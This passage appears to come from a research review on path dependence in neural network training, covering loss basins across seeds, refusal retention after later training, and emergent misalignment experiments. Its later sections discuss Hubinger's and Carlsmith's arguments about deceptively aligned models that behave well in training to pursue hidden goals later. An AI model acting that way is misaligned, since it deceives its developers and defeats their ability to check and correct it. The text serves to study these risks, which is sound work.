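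The picture also contained an unexpected fin, formed by spaces that follow other spaces, with those after longer runs of spaces lying further out. Wang and colleagues infer that the model counts spaces, but they have not found the mechanism. The local learning coefficient has a similar limitation. Earlier work on this model used turning points in λ to divide its training into five stages. Four of these coincide with known developments, such as the formation of induction heads, but the main change in the remaining stage has not been identified.

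### Four seeds of one language model

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models with the same design and data but different starting weights and data order. In the table, 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, counting both from zero.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Spaces split off during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0:1 | 1:0 | Yes |
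| 3 | 0:4 | 1:6 | No |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 | No |

All four serpents had similar bands and a fin, and repeated sequences separated from other tokens in the same way. But the fin developed differently. A group of spaces broke away from the body partway through training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues did not investigate why.

They conclude that chance decides which head does which job, while the architecture and data largely determine the overall organisation. The induction heads support this. Two of the four models have two and the others have one, so reordering heads can't make the circuits identical. Yet all four models continue repeated sequences by the same general method.

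The similarity of the pictures is weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues compared them mainly by eye, and UMAP distorts large distances. Most of the variation lies along the serpent's length, and models trained on the same text might favour the same tokens even if they reached their predictions differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a tension between wanting to find the same structure in every seed and wanting to detect real differences. A useful check would be to draw the same pictures for models known to follow different rules, such as the transformers that turned statements into questions. If those pictures also looked alike, the resemblance between the four serpents would be little evidence that the models share an algorithm.

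## What basins say about path dependence and learned goals

In the four language models, chance determined which attention heads did which job. Path dependence is how much the outcome of training depends on such chance details, including the initial weights and data order. One way to measure it is to let two runs share the first part of training and then separate them.

### When a run settles on a basin

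Frankle and colleagues ran this branching experiment on image classifiers:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end, with different data orders and different random alterations to the images.
3. Measure how far the error rises on the straight line between the finished copies.
4. Repeat for many values of k and find the earliest one after which the error hardly rises.

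| Network | Data | Earliest such point | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures use the error on test images. On the training images, which define the loss landscape, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle for any k they tried.

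Frankle and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained without any early commitment, simply because copies that separate late have less time to drift apart. They gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after separation, however late it happened, and restarted the learning-rate schedule each time. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

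After an early stage of training, later randomness no longer decides which basin these classifiers end up in. But both copies inherit their weights from one parent, and copies of a different parent could end up in a different basin.

Early commitment also correlated with how well pruned networks learned. Frankle and colleagues removed a trained network's smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from an early training step, and trained again. The heavily pruned networks they studied matched the full network's accuracy only when runs with different data orders ended without a barrier between them. When they reset the remaining weights of ResNet-20 to their initial values, the pruned network was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full one.

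### One changed weight

In the branching experiment, the two copies are trained with different random choices at every step after they branch. They might separate because this noise keeps pushing them apart, or because training itself amplifies small differences. To find out which, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the noise in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained both copies on the same data in the same order, and the only difference was a small change to one copy's weights when they branched.

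For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change 0.01% the size of the initial weights led to a large barrier when made at the start of training, and changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier.

The name comes from chaos theory, but the comparison is loose because neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially here, the way small differences do in a simple chaotic system.

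Larger batches, a slower initial increase in the learning rate, and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable against small changes. Combining the wider network with the slower increase still left barriers when the change was made at initialisation. Weight decay made training less stable, although it made attention heads more alike across seeds in Bali and colleagues' experiments. Stability against small changes and similarity between independent runs therefore seem to be different properties.

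Kwok and colleagues argue that the separated copies differ in function, not just in neuron order, because neuron matching did not lower the barriers at all. But matching may have failed because the copies start with their neurons in the same order, which would leave little to correct. Independently trained ResNet-20 networks of standard width also keep a large barrier after matching.

Their better evidence is that copies with higher barriers between them had less similar internal activity. Combining the outputs of less similar copies also gave higher accuracy, except in vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. This suggests that the less similar copies made different mistakes, but copies can make different mistakes while using the same algorithm.

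### Does longer pretraining remove the choice?

Pretrained networks are far more stable than randomly initialised ones, though how stable depends on the task. Fine-tuned BERT classifiers formed clusters, whereas RoBERTa, with longer pretraining on more data, showed no clear ones. A 2023 argument turned this contrast into a forecast about large language models:

1. BERT's pretraining stopped well before its loss had levelled off, and this is why its fine-tuned copies end up in different basins.
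2. Networks without a barrier between them use similar mechanisms, so fine-tuning a model with longer pretraining produces the same kind of network each time.
3. Large language models see most of their data only once, so their pretraining also stops before convergence.
4. Fine-tuning them should therefore be path-dependent, and runs with different seeds should generalise differently.

The proposed reason is that a partly trained model has many features that could each help with the new task, and which ones fine-tuning uses depends on chance. With more pretraining, one set of features would stand out as the most useful. If so, a small model trained for longer should give more consistent results than a large model with the same loss and less training.

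The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa only weakly supports this, because the two differ in more than pretraining length. Comparing checkpoints from one pretraining run is a better test. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the final checkpoint led to the largest barriers, which is the opposite of what the argument implies. They suspect that the model had become too specialised to its pretraining text, which it had seen about 100 times. They also fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, on school mathematics problems, and again found that longer pretraining can reduce stability.

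The claim that connected networks share a mechanism is even weaker. Lubana and colleagues left this converse open, and the largest version of BERT is a counterexample, because no barrier separated the fine-tuned copies that scored best and worst on HANS. So the absence of clusters in RoBERTa can't show that fine-tuning always produces the same strategy.

### Basins in large language models

The forecast concerns models much larger than BERT. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Benchmark scores stayed almost constant until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. They call this region of nearly constant scores a basin, and it was larger in larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that, at one level of noise,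 more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged.

This is a different kind of basin from the one in the forecast. Chen and colleagues counted right and wrong answers, and when they instead used the probabilities the model gave to the answers, the flat floor disappeared. They also looked at the area around single models rather than the line between two fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning can still change behaviour in a wide basin. Ten steps of training on harmful data moved Qwen2.5-7B in a direction along which its safety score collapsed quickly while its other abilities remained.

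A direct test is to train a model with two different seeds and measure performance along the straight line between the resulting weights. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) ran this test on a small model that makes decisions in a single pass, fine-tuning it twice from the same released weights. For one recipe, accuracy dipped by 0.7 percentage points along the line (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.5). For a second recipe, the dip was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero, and the special skill that recipe taught held up along the whole line. These runs show little evidence of separate basins, but the forecast remains open because the small model is no substitute for a large language model.

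Whether language models trained from different seeds end up making similar predictions may depend on their size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models pretrained from different seeds. The models began with nearly uniform predictions, quickly became alike, quickly diverged and then slowly grew more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions converged more reliably for common words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words.

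This pattern explains part of the early fall in agreement between the Pythia seeds. But models that assign similar probabilities to ordinary text can still follow different rules, like those the question-forming transformers learned.

### Models that look alike until further training

Path dependence can also not show up until the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a language model with a billion weights, trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. They then gave all six the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then the same preference training, which rewards the better of two answers.

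Just before instruction training, one copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them). After instruction training, the two differed by only about one percentage point on refusal, ability and instruction following. Preference training then reduced their refusals by different amounts. The table shows each drop in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests.

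| Test | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 |

The same thing happened when the final stage was reinforcement learning on greatest common divisor problems. The two copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

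To separate the effect of the data's order from that of its content, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The copy trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points on XSTest, and the one trained on it first lost 50.7. The advantage of safety text shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the copies branched off after 4 trillion tokens, a point at which 500 million tokens are a much smaller share of the total.

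This is good evidence that training history affects a safety-relevant behaviour, but the experimenters changed the data deliberately, so it doesn't show how much random seeds matter. Nor does refusing requests mean that a model has a safe goal. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier of harmful output showed at most a weak difference between the two copies.

### Why path dependence matters for goals

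In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger treats path dependence as central to whether training produces an aligned model or a deceptively aligned one. A deceptively aligned model has a goal that its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Because the two models behave identically during training, which one developers get depends on which solution training tends to find.

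Under high path dependence, the order in which a model learns things is decisive. Hubinger's example is a game-playing agent that should collect a coin. The coin is always at the right-hand edge of the screen, so the agent learns to go right, which is a proxy for the intended goal. Harder training environments then expose the difference, and he considers three ways in which training might respond:

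- It corrects the proxy until it matches the intended goal, before the model understands that it is in training. The model then simply has the right goal.
- The model understands the training process first, and training replaces the proxy with a pointer to whatever the developers want. Getting this pointer exactly right may take many steps.
- The model understands the training process first, and the proxy turns into a long-term goal. Good behaviour in training now serves that goal, so performance improves at once and training has no further reason to correct the goal.

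Hubinger thinks the last route is the easiest, because it needs only one fairly simple change. Under low path dependence, the route doesn't matter and training settles on whichever solution it favours overall, so he compares the candidate models by simplicity and speed. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, so its goal can be very simple, whereas an aligned model has to represent a complicated one. The deceptive model is slower, though, because it must work out each time that behaving well serves its goal.

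Hubinger sees deception as a serious risk whether path dependence is high or low, but the remedies differ. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger point out that high path dependence would make checks halfway through training more useful, because a good property found then would probably last. Early interventions would also have lasting effects, but two companies using slightly different procedures might get models with very different goals. Under low path dependence, results would be consistent between companies, but late changes could wipe out any property an early check had found.

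Hebbar and Hubinger acknowledge that consistency between runs and consistency over time might not be opposites. Even consistency between runs depends on how much detail one compares, since networks trained on modular addition can learn different frequencies. Lu and colleagues' results add a problem for checks made halfway through training, because two models can pass the same behavioural tests and then respond differently to the same further training.

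They also suggest that having many low-loss paths between different solutions might make training less path-dependent. Evidence from image classifiers counts against a simple version of this idea. Curved low-loss paths join many independently trained classifiers, but gradient descent doesn't necessarily follow them, so changing one weight at the start of training can still send a run to a different basin.

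*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) raises the possibility that arguments about the training path are irrelevant, if SGD favours or disfavours deceptive models in a direct comparison with the alternatives. Emergent misalignment offers a rare chance to make such a comparison, but between two kinds of harmful behaviour rather than between an honest model and a deceptive one.

### Narrow and general misalignment

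Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on harmful examples from one field makes a model behave badly in many others. A model trained to give bad medical advice might also endorse violence when asked about politics. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine would also fit the training data.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, set out to produce both solutions and compare them. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave the general one. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not isolate the narrow one, because the model either still became generally misaligned or hardly learned to give bad advice at all. What worked was a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine:

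total = loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

KL divergence measures how far one model's predicted probabilities are from another's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
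| Bad medical advice with the penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

Some models trained with a weak penalty scored 0% on general questions but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. The comparison therefore uses only models that stayed narrow under this scaling.

They compared three pairs of solutions, all of which changed a single layer of a 48-layer model. One pair added a fixed vector to the layer's activity, and the other two added small trainable matrices of different sizes to its weights. The general solution came out ahead on each measure:

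- **Loss.** It fitted the bad medical advice better, even when each solution was scaled to the size that suited it best.
- **Efficiency.** It generally needed a smaller change to the model to reach its lowest loss.
- **Stability.** When the researchers mixed random noise into the trained weights, its loss rose less at every noise level.

They then removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training on the medical data. The models became generally misaligned.

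The general solution fits medical examples better, which is surprising because both solutions can give bad medical advice. One hypothesis from the discussion under the post is that a narrow model must first classify a question as medical or not, and the loss penalises rare mistakes heavily. For example, if a general model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on every question, its average loss is 0.105. A narrow model might give it 0.95 on 95% of questions but only 0.05 on the rest, which it misclassifies as non-medical. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.905, but its loss is 0.199. The post does not test this explanation.

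The narrow solution seems to lie on a slope in the landscape of the medical loss alone, rather than in a basin of its own. It was stable only while the penalty was part of the loss. Once the penalty was removed, gradient descent moved the model away from it, much as weight decay moves a grokking network away from its memorised answers. A reader asked whether a barrier separates the two solutions, and Soligo and colleagues replied that plots might follow but gave no measurement.

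A different search also failed to find a competing minimum. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules that might steer it to different minima. They looked for a run that was better aligned in general with the same or lower training loss. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they used more test questions, and no convincing case remained. The runs may have reached one minimum, or several that all produce general misalignment.

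Together, these experiments suggest that this kind of fine-tuning has low path dependence, at least when data are plentiful. With very few examples, however, Soligo and colleagues obtained narrow misalignment without the penalty, by training repeatedly on about four examples with the smaller matrices or 15 to 25 with the larger ones, although these models gave bad medical advice much less often.

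Small details of the data can also mislead researchers about how lasting such changes are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were similar, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and thirteen datasets, but it uses only one fine-tuning seed for each combination, so it doesn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

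### What the evidence says about goals

These experiments measured answers, refusals and loss, but none observed a model's goal directly. A model can give malicious answers without pursuing a long-term goal. The table separates what researchers have measured from what others infer about goals.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data favours general misalignment over narrow | Measured in chat models, as answers to questions |
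| The last text in pretraining affects how well refusals survive later training | Measured in language models with about a billion weights |
| Different seeds can give a large language model different goals | Extrapolated from BERT classifiers and small transformers |
| Training leads to the same goal whatever the seed | Extrapolated partly from grokking on arithmetic |
| A model's goals become fixed early in training | Extrapolated from image and text classifiers |
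| Training favours deceptive goals over intended ones | Argued from simplicity and the likely order of learning, not measured |

Such extrapolations can be hard to notice when one sentence combines several results. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that chance produces clusters of generalisation behaviour near the point where an ability emerges, and that these clusters correspond to different loss basins and internal mechanisms. They cite a separate study for each part. The behavioural clusters come from Zhao, Qin and colleagues' work on tasks such as forming questions, while the basins come from fine-tuned BERT classifiers. Biderman, Khan and colleagues don't need the link between clusters and basins to argue for studying how behaviour develops during training, but anyone claiming that basins reveal a model's goals would need it.
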